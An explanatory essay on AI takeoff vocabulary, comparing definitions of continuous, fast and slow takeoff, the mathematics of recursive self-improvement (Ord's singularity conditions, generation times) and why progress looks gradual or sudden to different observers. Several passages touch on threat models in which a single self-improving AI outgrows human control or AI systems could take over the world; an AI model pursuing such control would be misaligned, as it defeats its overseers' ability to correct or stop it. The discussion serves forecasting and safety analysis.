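# Is "continuous" versus "discontinuous" AI takeoff a meaningful distinction if self-improvement is incremental for the AI?

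## What do people mean by a continuous or a discontinuous AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or from the point where it begins to transform the economy, to far beyond human ability. Forecasters call a takeoff continuous if capabilities grow roughly as past progress would lead people to expect, and discontinuous if some advance is far above that trend. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast.

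Much of the disagreement about takeoff concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. The AI may change itself or build a successor. In ordinary AI development, people design each new model with growing help from existing models, whereas in a self-improvement loop the AI takes over that work and each AI builds a better one.

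### From Good's argument to "foom"

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He welcomed the prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

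This argument is short and leaves much open. Good didn't estimate how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to design. He also didn't say in that passage whether the machine could turn its designs into working hardware without human engineers and factories. His conclusion is consistent with either a thousand modest improvements over thirty years or one enormous improvement in an afternoon. People who accept the explosion have disagreed at length about almost everything else.

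The later *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, starts from this passage. So does *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares that debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

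Yudkowsky defended the idea of a "hard takeoff", or "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world can no longer control it. Matthew Barnett notes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that Yudkowsky first proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism and later suggested that a hard takeoff might not need it.

Hanson's opposing view is often called "slow" takeoff, which is unfair to him because he argued that AI could make economic output double in a matter of months. He rejected the idea that one project, or a handful, would outstrip everyone else. He expected many projects to advance together and the decisive technology to be whole brain emulation, in which human minds are copied into computers. So the debate that gave the field its vocabulary was at least as much about where growth would happen as about how fast it would be.

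### Four definitions that people confuse

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set much of this vocabulary aside and classified takeoffs by how long they last. His takeoff begins when a system is roughly human-level and ends when it is strongly superintelligent, which for Bostrom means that its intellect is vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these ranges because governments and other institutions could respond to a change that lasts decades but could hardly respond to one that lasts only days.

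Even this simple scheme conflicts with other definitions. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, counts a takeoff as hard if it lasts anything from minutes to months, so a three-month takeoff is hard by the wiki's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. The start and end points are also hard to define. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the classic measure of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across intellectual work in general) to superintelligence. She calls both terms very slippery and prefers to measure takeoff by what AI does in the outside world.

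Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, had already tied the definition to world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. "Complete" means that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, any takeoff in a growing economy would count as slow, because any four years that contain a one-year doubling also contain at least a doubling.

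The word "slow" is misleading. At growth of 3 per cent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff, it has to grow by about 19 per cent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. This counts as slow because even faster growth comes later.

Christiano bases his case on the observation that people usually manage to build a slightly worse version of a thing before they build the thing itself. He therefore expects that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it will already be good enough to transform the world. On this view, a slower takeoff means that AI has a larger effect sooner. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay in 2021, called this framing disingenuous. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

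*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may improve steadily for years while it makes up only a small part of the economy, and then dominate total output quite late. This is awkward for the output test. Suppose that everything other than AI produces a constant 100 units a year, and that the AI-driven part starts at 0.2 units and quadruples every year, running through roughly 0.8, 3, 12.5, 50 and 200. Total output grows by only half over the first four years, to about 150, and then doubles to about 300 in the fifth. Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff, although the AI part never departed from its trend of quadrupling every year.

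*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) defines a continuous takeoff as one in which the development of powerful AI follows a path "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". Barnett later traced the idea to Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts. Grace had defined a discontinuity as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. She measured its size by how many years of earlier progress the advance equaled.

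Barnett distinguished continuous progress from slow progress. His example was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a kind of AI that produces images. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Four years is quick by most standards, but no project leapt far ahead of the others. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power.

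Barnett also argued that recursive self-improvement is compatible with continuity. By the time anyone has Good's ultraintelligent machine, people will already have a machine that is almost ultraintelligent, so the new machine's advantage over humans and existing machines together will be modest. That advantage may compound exponentially, but so does ordinary economic growth, which few people call a discontinuity. This reply works against anyone who infers a jump from the mere existence of a feedback loop. It is weaker against someone who thinks the last improvement before the ultraintelligent machine will be large, because Barnett assumes the nearly-as-good predecessor without arguing for it at length.

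The definition is also somewhat loose. Barnett explained it by adding that no single project jumps ahead and creates an AI much more competent than any before it, but that is a different condition from staying on trend. A published discovery could lift every laboratory above the trend at once without creating a leader. One company could also stay exactly on trend while others fell behind, as Barnett acknowledged. He pointed to the rifle, which improved gradually over decades and still gave the countries able to manufacture it a large advantage over those that could not.

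Whether a development counts as discontinuous also depends on which trend the forecaster extrapolates. Barnett concedes in the 2020 catalogue that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier century would have badly underestimated progress in the later one, and by the definition would have had to call the Industrial Revolution discontinuous. A forecaster who expected a series of ever faster growth phases, as Hanson does, would have been less surprised.

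In mathematics, "continuous" has a different meaning. A function is continuous if it has no gaps, meaning that its value changes as little as one likes over a short enough interval. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) illustrates this with two cliffs. One is a step function, which goes from low to high at a single point. The other climbs extremely steeply without a break, and from far away the two look the same. For example, the curve 1/(1 + e^(−1000t)), with t in years, is continuous, yet it rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of its full height in a little over three days. An AI that followed such a curve would be continuous in the mathematical sense but still disastrous for planners, which is why some of Barnett's readers asked him to say "gradual" or "incremental" instead.

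| Term | Who and when | What it measures | What makes a takeoff hard, fast or discontinuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, "foom" | Yudkowsky, 2008 | The lead of one AI system over the rest of the world | One system quickly outgrows everyone's power to control it |
| Slow, moderate and fast takeoff | Bostrom, 2014 | Calendar time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence | The passage takes minutes, hours or days |
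| Slow and fast takeoff | Christiano, 2018 | Growth of world output | Output doubles in one year before it has completed a doubling over four |
| Continuous takeoff | Barnett, 2019 | Progress compared with the past trend | Some advance lands far above the trend |

Barnett argued that the distinction matters for safety. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, people can notice when a system pursues the wrong goal, shut it down and correct the next one, with help from other AIs that are nearly as capable. If one system suddenly surpasses everything else, its makers have to get its goals right the first time. How people prepare therefore depends partly on which kind of takeoff they expect, and confused vocabulary can lead them to prepare for the wrong one.

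### The complaint of September 2024

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (Arnold, 2024) argues that a "slow" takeoff could finish sooner than a "fast" one. Arnold had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano, who popularised the term, expected takeoff to be both smoother and later, so the term became associated with both ideas. But in a smooth takeoff people use AI to build more AI from early on, which could bring the end of the process closer, whereas in a sharp takeoff they make serious use of AI for AI development only near the end. Arnold worried in particular that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

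Arnold's complaint depends on distinguishing how long a takeoff lasts, how smooth it is, and when it arrives. One person who replied to him gave an example that separates the three. Suppose developers can reach superintelligence simply by training AI with more computation, and that the first economically transformative AI requires 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations and superintelligence requires 10^34. The takeoff is smooth because there are no breakthroughs and progress never abruptly speeds up. It is short because superintelligence requires only about 3.3 times as much computation as transformative AI, so if developers increase their computation by that factor every year, the takeoff lasts one year. It also comes late because both amounts are so large. Starting from a training run of 10^27 operations, growth at that rate would take more than twelve years to reach transformative AI.

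The same commenter observed that whether a predicted date counts as late depends on when the prediction is made. They thought a smooth, short takeoff before 2029 was fairly likely, but the same prediction made in 2000 would have counted as "long timelines", the field's usual term for a distant arrival date.

Arnold suggested replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with "soft" and "hard". He was also content with "continuous" and "discontinuous", though he doubted that people would put up with so many syllables. Another commenter objected that these words mislead too.

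The commenter argued that words such as "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" still sound like "slow", and suggest progress steady enough for normal people to get their bearings, follow events and exert control. But the scenario that forecasters describe with these words might look abrupt to those same people. This point about connotation is hard to dispute, since Christiano's slow takeoff has the world economy doubling in four years.

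One proposal is that the scenarios differ mainly in where AI progress takes place. It may happen "externally", in an economy and research community of many people and firms, or "internally", in an opaque process of self-improvement within one AI system or a set of them. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued over something close to this in 2008, and Barnett's catalogue describes a similar idea from Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler thought it a mistake to sort AI systems into those that improve themselves and those that do not, because technology already helps make better technology, and so the world as a whole improves itself. In his view, self-improvement lies on a scale, where at one end the entire world works to improve a system, and at the other a single system improves only itself and gains very little from outside.

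The commenter made much the same allowance. They thought there was "a mostly smooth continuum of scenarios" between the external and the internal kind, and were unsure whether the scenarios formed any meaningful clusters. This concession is important because it applies to the commenter's own distinction as much as to anybody else's. If most plausible takeoffs lie somewhere in the middle, "internal" and "external" will describe few of them well. A distinction can still be useful when cases lie on a continuum, as with rich and poor countries, but somebody has to say how to measure a takeoff's position along it.

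The commenter also wrote that even in a hard takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, the self-improvement is still continuous "from the AI's own perspective", or, more accurately, incremental. The quoted phrase can simply mean that one counts progress in the system's own steps or generations instead of in days or years. It need not imply that the AI experiences anything. Counted this way, even a runaway loop is a series of improvements that build on one another, however quickly they happen.

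The correction from "continuous" to "incremental" changes the claim. A process is incremental if it advances by small steps, and continuous in Barnett's sense if it stays near the trend. A self-improvement loop could take small steps at an ever greater pace and leave the trend far behind, which would make it both incremental and discontinuous. None of the four definitions in the table refers to the size of the steps inside the AI, so the comment refutes none of them as written. But it raises the question of whether a "discontinuous" takeoff is itself broken or abrupt, or whether the word only describes how the process compares with somebody's expectations.

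If the steps are small in both kinds of takeoff, the commenter thought a hard takeoff differs in that almost nothing besides the AI itself is relevant to the process. The commenter therefore tentatively suggested "external" and "internal", or "economic" and "unilateral", as better names, but Arnold found them too opinionated about the mechanism.

The comment thus combines three claims that are best tested separately. The first is that whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on who is judging it, the clock, measure and trend they use, and how much access they have to the AI. The second is that runaway self-improvement is a series of small gains when counted in the AI's own steps. The third is that almost nothing beyond the AI contributes to the self-improvement loop. Any of these could be true without the others. An AI might improve itself in tiny steps but need new chips and human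 engineers for each one. An AI that needed no outside help might make a single huge leap. Two observers might disagree about whether progress was sudden even if people had done all the work.

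## How can runaway self-improvement consist of small steps?

A self-improvement loop runs away if each improvement makes later ones easier or quicker to find. No single improvement has to be large. How far and how fast the loop goes depends on how much each round gains and how long each round takes.

### One trip round the loop

A round of self-improvement begins when an AI proposes a change to itself or to the process that will produce its successor. It might suggest a more efficient training method, write new practice problems, or revise its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It then tests the change, usually in a small experiment. If the results improve, the AI or its developers adopt the change at once or include it in the training of a new model, and the better system proposes the next change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev,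 2026) divides the work similarly, into generating, evaluating, training and deploying each successor.

For example, an AI can help improve its successor by producing training data. Checking the answer to a mathematical problem is often easier than finding it, so an AI can write and attempt many problems, and developers can keep the ones whose answers pass the check and train the next model on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this works fairly well in mathematics and coding, where such checks exist. Each batch of problems might make the next model only a little better, but that model can then write and solve slightly harder problems.

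An improvement continues the loop only if it makes the system better at improving AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this condition to Yudkowsky, who defined recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance on tasks. A model that becomes better at translating Portuguese, for example, may be no better at designing training methods. Burtsev notes that even a highly autonomous research system may pass on little of what it finds, because its results fail evaluation, nobody can run them safely, or they never reach the successor.

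The size of a step therefore depends on how good the AI's ideas are, how many of them survive testing, how many changes developers collect before they produce a new version, and how much room for improvement remains. Bostrom calls a system's resistance to further improvement "recalcitrance". The higher it is, the less a given amount of effort gains. He suggested that recalcitrance might fall quickly as a system becomes more powerful, based on how fast hardware and software had improved in the past. According to *Summary*, a short guide to the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad finds this implausible, because fifty years of enormous improvements in hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. His evidence concerns hardware, and better algorithms might behave differently, but it is still a good reason not to assume that steps will stay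 the same size.

Each step takes one generation time, which is the calendar time needed to go round the loop once. This includes thinking of a change, writing the code, running the experiments, and training and evaluating the new system. A faster AI can shorten the thinking and the coding, but a training run that needs three months on the available chips will still take three months until somebody finds a method that needs less computation or gets more chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples of how much generation times can vary. An AI could redesign a scaffold in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

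### An example with steps of 5 per cent

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that each generation of AI is 5 per cent more capable than the last and that the first generation takes 10 days. Suppose also that generation time is inversely proportional to capability, so an AI twice as capable produces its successor in half the time.

The second generation then takes 10/1.05 days, or about nine and a half, and the third takes about nine. After n steps the total elapsed time is

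210 × (1 − 1.05^−n) days.

Each tenfold gain in capability takes about 47 steps, because 1.05 to the power of 47 is roughly 10. But the first tenfold gain takes about 189 days, the second about 19 and the third about 2. No step is larger than 5 per cent, yet on paper capability passes every finite level before day 210, because the total time given by the formula stays below 210 days however large n becomes.

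A runaway process can be incremental in the sense that each generation improves on the last by the same modest amount. Progress accelerates in calendar time only because the interval between generations shrinks.

The result depends heavily on generation time shrinking forever. At a thousand times the original capability, a generation lasts about 14 minutes. At a million times, it lasts less than a second, in which the AI would have to invent, test and install an improvement. A more sensible version of the example sets a minimum of one day per generation. The first tenfold gain still takes about 189 days, because generation time only reaches the minimum at the end of it. Every later tenfold gain takes about 47 days, so growth from then on is only exponential.

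The floor removes the infinity but does not make the process slow. Growth of 5 per cent a day still multiplies capability by more than 50 million in a year.

### Which loops explode?

Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, set out in August 2026 to find the conditions for the most extreme kinds of growth. He begins with an equation that economists often use for technological progress:

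dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of an AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 0, capability has no effect and growth is linear. If r is below 0, progress becomes harder as A rises, so growth is slower than linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, and if r is 1, it is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

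Doubling times help explain why r = 1 is the dividing line. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. If r is 1/2, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If r is 1, they all take equally long. If r is 2, each takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, infinitely many occur within four years. Even if r is just 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first.

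The 5 per cent example without a floor follows this equation with r = 2. At the end of each generation, capability equals 210/(210 − t), where t is the number of days since the start. Capability doubles after about 105 days and again about 52 days later.

Ord says the curve has a singularity if it reaches infinity at a finite date. He uses the word only in this mathematical sense, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. A singularity in a model shows that some factor the model omits must become dominant before that date. The model can still be useful, because it may describe growth well across a huge range of capability before it fails.

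Economists chose the power A^r largely for convenience, so Ord replaces it with any function f(A) and asks when dA/dt = f(A) produces a singularity. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral has a finite value, A reaches infinity at that date, but if it grows without limit, there is no singularity. The function f must also stay above zero throughout, or progress stops early. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) had already applied tests of this kind to recursive improvement and tried to connect them with limits on power, bandwidth, memory and capital.

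Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although this can't happen with the power equation. His main example is dA/dt = A log A. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes about 0.7 units of time, the second about 0.4 and the third about 0.3. For large n, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units. The doublings keep getting quicker, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many of them take infinitely long. A therefore stays finite at every date, even though its growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

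A table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists many such functions. A selection, leaving out constants, shows how narrow the gap is between exponential growth and a singularity:

| Rate of improvement, f(A) | How A grows over time t | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | in a straight line | No |
| √A | like t² | No |
| A | like e^t | No |
| A log A | like e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | like e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
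| A² | like 1/(t* − t) | Yes |

Ord suggests how A log A might arise, where A is the number of AI researchers at work. If they learn from one another, each might become slightly more productive as their numbers grow, in proportion to log A. Multiplying the number of researchers by the productivity of each gives A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument years before, and preferred this form because it avoided an infinite result. But if the researchers duplicate one another's work, or ideas become harder to find, growth can easily fall outside this narrow range. Ord himself says that this would be little more than an interesting footnote if the equation were the whole story.

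### Why generation time decides the matter

The equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next, but real feedback comes in rounds. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that listeners hear a steady rise, and a smooth equation describes it well. If each round of self-improvement takes months, the approximation is much worse.

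Ord therefore counts rounds. If Aₙ is capability after n rounds, then the next round brings it to Aₙ + f(Aₙ). Suppose first that every round takes the same time. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite whatever f is. The same holds if rounds become shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because only finitely many still fit.

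A singularity becomes possible again if rounds shorten without limit and do so fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time has no upper limit, just like the sum of the doublings under A log A. But if each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls the requirement that they fit the Zeno condition. His boundlessness condition requires that the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount. His "Singularity Theorem" states that a loop that advances in rounds has a singularity exactly when it meets both conditions.

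A loop can't compensate for failing one condition by doing extremely well on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but there is no singularity because the rounds don't shorten quickly enough. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink towards zero, but A still goes to infinity in a finite time.

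The second case is the best mathematical support for the commenter on Arnold's post. Growth can be as explosive as mathematics allows even though each step is smaller than the last. The 5 per cent example also meets both conditions if it has no floor. With a floor, it fails the Zeno condition, even if each step gains 500 per cent.

Doubling time depends on both generation time, which is the length of a round, and the size of the gain from each round. If the gains grow quickly enough, doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round still takes three months. Reports that some measure of AI progress is doubling faster and faster therefore don't show that the rounds are getting shorter.

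Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but he doubts it could keep improving for long without a change to the underlying model. The slower loops can speed up by a large factor, but each probably has some minimum time.

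He concludes that an explosion would probably go through phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. This explosive phase ends when generation time can't fall any further, possibly long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Growth is then exponential again but much steeper, provided that each round still improves capability by a constant proportion. Eventually capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

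It is a substantial assumption that each round improves the system by a constant proportion. Ord notes that if each round added a fixed amount instead, growth after the explosive phase would only be linear. Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns suggests that growth may be closer to this slower pattern, but it doesn't settle how an automated loop would behave.

Burtsev reaches a similar limit from a different model, in which an improvement affects research only after a delay. He finds that even if the amount of research per month grows without bound, the feedback can't amplify itself arbitrarily fast unless the development cycle gets shorter. If each gain leads to twice as much gain one cycle later, its effects can at most double per cycle. He also finds that research can become hard enough to end the amplification, no matter what threshold the loop crossed earlier. This agreement adds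 some weight to Ord's result, but Burtsev and Ord both assume that feedback takes time to return, and the limit follows largely from that assumption.

Two of Ord's other findings make the absence of a singularity less reassuring in practice. The first is that no stretch of data can show whether a process has a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, because the answer depends on the process's behaviour at every level up to infinity. Suppose that an AI's capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times higher after the first twelve months, but there would never be a singularity. Many people would still take the first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

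Fast progress doesn't require an unusual growth curve. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of human progress would arrive every year, but the curve would keep the same shape. Such a change could count as dramatic under both Christiano's test and Bostrom's time ranges. Ord's classes describe only the form of growth, so a process on the mild side of his dividing line could still overwhelm the people trying to manage it.

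### Whose perspective is "the AI's own perspective"?

The commenter's phrase suggests a single AI that looks back on its own steady development. That may fit an AI that adjusts its own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) or rewrites its scaffold, since it might count as the same system throughout. But if each generation is a new model that its predecessor designed and trained, no single AI goes through the whole process or observes all of it. In the 5 per cent example, the first generation no longer takes part when the hundredth is at work, and the hundredth knows about the first only from records.

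Burtsev goes further and treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research and development system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure and evaluation procedures. On that view, the thing that improves in small steps is more like an organisation than an AI. This fits AI development as long as people still take part, but it would fit less well if the process became as closed as the commenter imagined.

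The lineage objection doesn't refute the claim that the steps are small. Biologists can say that a species changed little from one generation to the next without supposing that any animal watched the whole change. Similarly, one can say that each AI is slightly better than the one that built it, without mentioning the AI's perspective. But the claim then loses some of its force, because "continuous from the AI's own perspective" sounds like testimony from a participant who found nothing abrupt, while the reworded version is an engineering claim that somebody has to check.

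The phrase has more content if capability in the 5 per cent example means speed, so that an AI with a capability of 10 does ten days of original-speed work in one day. Before the floor takes effect, every generation then does the same amount of work, equal to ten days at the original speed, and gains the same 5 per cent. Measured in work instead of days, the runaway process is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed generation time. This is probably the strongest version of what the commenter had in mind.

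A floor of one day per successor reverses the comparison. An AI with a capability of 100 does a hundred days of original-speed work in that day, but the gain is still only 5 per cent. Capability still grows exponentially over time, but it now rises only in proportion to the total work done, so progress measured against work is slowing down. A fast AI that had to wait for training runs and experiments might reasonably describe this period of exponential growth as a slowdown.

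It is also unclear what counts as one step. Ord admits that some feedback loops won't have distinct generations. Several loops can also run at the same time, with a scaffold that changes every hour and a new model every few months. Within a single training run, a model's weights go through a huge number of tiny adjustments. Transformer mentions AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours of training by playing games and learning from the results. Each adjustment changed the program very little, but by the end it played far better than at the start. If every adjustment counts as a step, almost any modern AI system improved in small steps, including one that most people would call a sudden breakthrough. The claim that self-improvement is incremental is therefore informative only if a step means one full cycle of the feedback loop.

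### When the steps are large

The steps in a self-improvement loop need not be small, and some of Ord's equations describe loops with enormous ones. For example, if capability A starts at 2 and each round adds A², it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then, in the fourth round, more than three million. Each system still builds the next, as in Good's argument, but the fourth step is too large to call incremental.

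The two features of the 5 per cent example, small steps and runaway growth, also constrain each other. If no step exceeds a fixed percentage and no round is shorter than some minimum, capability can grow at most exponentially. To do better than that for long, a loop needs either shorter rounds or larger steps. Even a plain tenfold gain in a year requires very different steps depending on generation time:

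| Generation time | Gain needed in each generation for a tenfold gain in a year |
|---|---|
| Six months | about 216% |
| Three months | about 78% |
| One month | about 21% |
| One week | about 4.5% |
| One day | about 0.6% |

So the commenter's picture is most plausible for loops that take days or weeks. If each generation requires a new training run of several months, rapid progress has to come in large steps, even if each improvement is small. Suppose that AI researchers find 50 improvements during a long training run, each worth 1 per cent, and that their effects multiply. If developers save them all for the next run, the new model is about 64 per cent more capable than the last. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improvement because larger jumps between released models would leave society without intermediate systems to learn from.

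A single discovery could also make a large difference. According to Transformer, AI will likely need new paradigms to learn much more from each example. A method that achieved this might improve many abilities at once. Burtsev also allows that a major scientific or architectural advance could make further improvement possible after an older approach had nearly run out. A self-improving AI might therefore make tiny gains for months, then find one such idea and make a large gain.

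The main reason to expect otherwise is Christiano's point, recounted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. New methods often work badly at first and improve through many small refinements. But this shows only that somebody could have built the intermediate system. The argument also assumes that many people are trying many things, so that somebody usually does build it. A single automated project that needs months of computing time for each generation has good reason to skip the slightly better model and wait for the much better one.

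If Ord is right about the quick loops, the incremental picture is in some difficulty. Loops that run in seconds or hours can easily consist of small steps, but he expects them to stop producing gains unless the underlying model also changes. Changing the model currently takes much longer, which favours larger steps. The incremental picture would be stronger if AI found ways to update a model often without a long new training run each time. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Together with the gain from each generation, those figures would show whether a particular loop advances by small steps.

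## Why can the same progress look gradual to one observer and sudden to another?

People can agree about every step a self-improving AI takes and still disagree about whether its rise was sudden. They may measure time or progress differently, compare the progress with different past trends, or know different amounts about an AI that a company keeps secret.

### Calendar time, the AI's time and keeping up

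In the example with 5 per cent steps, someone who counts generations sees steady gains, while someone who counts days sees progress speed up sharply. Both are describing the same AI accurately.

Progress can also look slower to an observer who thinks faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells a partly imaginary argument between Yudkowsky and Kurzweil about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every year and a half. Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil to suppose that some minds think a million times as fast as people, and doubted that such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If they did, perhaps because factories take time to build, people would see chips improve at the usual pace, while the fast minds would have a million and a half years of thinking time between generations.

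Many people care less about either clock than about whether humans can keep up. A commenter under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* thought this concern was closest to what Hanson meant in 2008. The commenter distinguished how much faster AI gets smarter than humans do from how fast an intelligence explosion happens in calendar time.

The comparison with humans depends on coupling, which is how far people keep pace with AI by learning from it, understanding its internal workings, using it in their own research and sharing what they find. The commenter called this a "locking force". Suppose an AI's research ability rises tenfold in a year. A laboratory that uses the AI at every stage, and understands what it produces, might become eight times as productive, so the AI's lead over the laboratory would grow by only a quarter. If the laboratory made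 no use of the AI, the lead would grow tenfold.

If people are closely coupled to AI, a fast rise will feel slow to them. The commenter suggested that a dispute about continuity might then be about something else, such as the size of the largest single jump in ability. If coupling is weak, whether the takeoff looks sudden depends on its speed in calendar time.

The commenter saw no strong reason for people to stay coupled to AI. They expected an AGI's thoughts to be highly alien, and expected new ways of thinking to produce still more powerful ones at an increasing pace. They guessed that Christiano might disagree because people could learn enough about directing and understanding AI during the slower part of a takeoff to keep up with the faster part, even if that faster part would overwhelm people today. The commenter thought this unlikely because they considered it extremely hard to make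 AI do what people intend, and saw no reason why progress on that problem should keep pace with AI's abilities.

Both views are conjectures about how well people will understand systems that nobody has built. How closely people keep up with AI also varies. A programmer who works with AI all day may see each new version as a small change from the last, while the same progress may look sudden to a legislator who hears about AI twice a year.

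Another participant in the discussion proposed that governments measure the time from when senior officials grasp that AGI and superintelligence are coming to when some set of AI systems could take over the world if they chose to. Both moments are vague, as the participant admitted, and they depend on who is in office as well as on the AI. But a government can take unprecedented action only during that interval, so an official has more reason to care about its length than about the number of AI generations within it.

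In the same discussion, one commenter described Christiano's "slow" takeoff as an industrial revolution a hundred times faster. If the original took about 150 years, the repeat would take 18 months. A reply suggested that Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years, which is still very little time for a country to change its laws, schools and industries.

### The choice of measure

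Progress in chess programs can look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), responds to readers' objections to an earlier post about these programs. The earlier post showed that their Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, had risen in a remarkably straight line for decades, and argued from this that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms sometimes bring less than exponential improvement in performance. Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

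Under the Elo rating formula, the same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on which measure an observer plots. A player rated 400 points above another can expect to score about ten points for every one the other scores. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year and always plays the same opponent, whose rating stays fixed and is 400 points higher at the start. The program's rating rises in a straight line. The ratio of its expected score to its opponent's grows exponentially, by about a third every year. Its expected share of the points follows an S-curve, rising from 9 per cent to 91 per cent over sixteen years, with most of the gain in the middle eight.

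For AI as a whole, people don't even agree on what to measure. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speeds, Christiano asked whether one could measure how quickly researchers improve their AI systems. Yudkowsky thought one obviously couldn't, and asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. He felt that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but couldn't say what had been faster. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, or how quickly the quality or revenue of AI's output rises when investment stays fixed. Yudkowsky was interested in the first measure but doubted that it tracked anything important.

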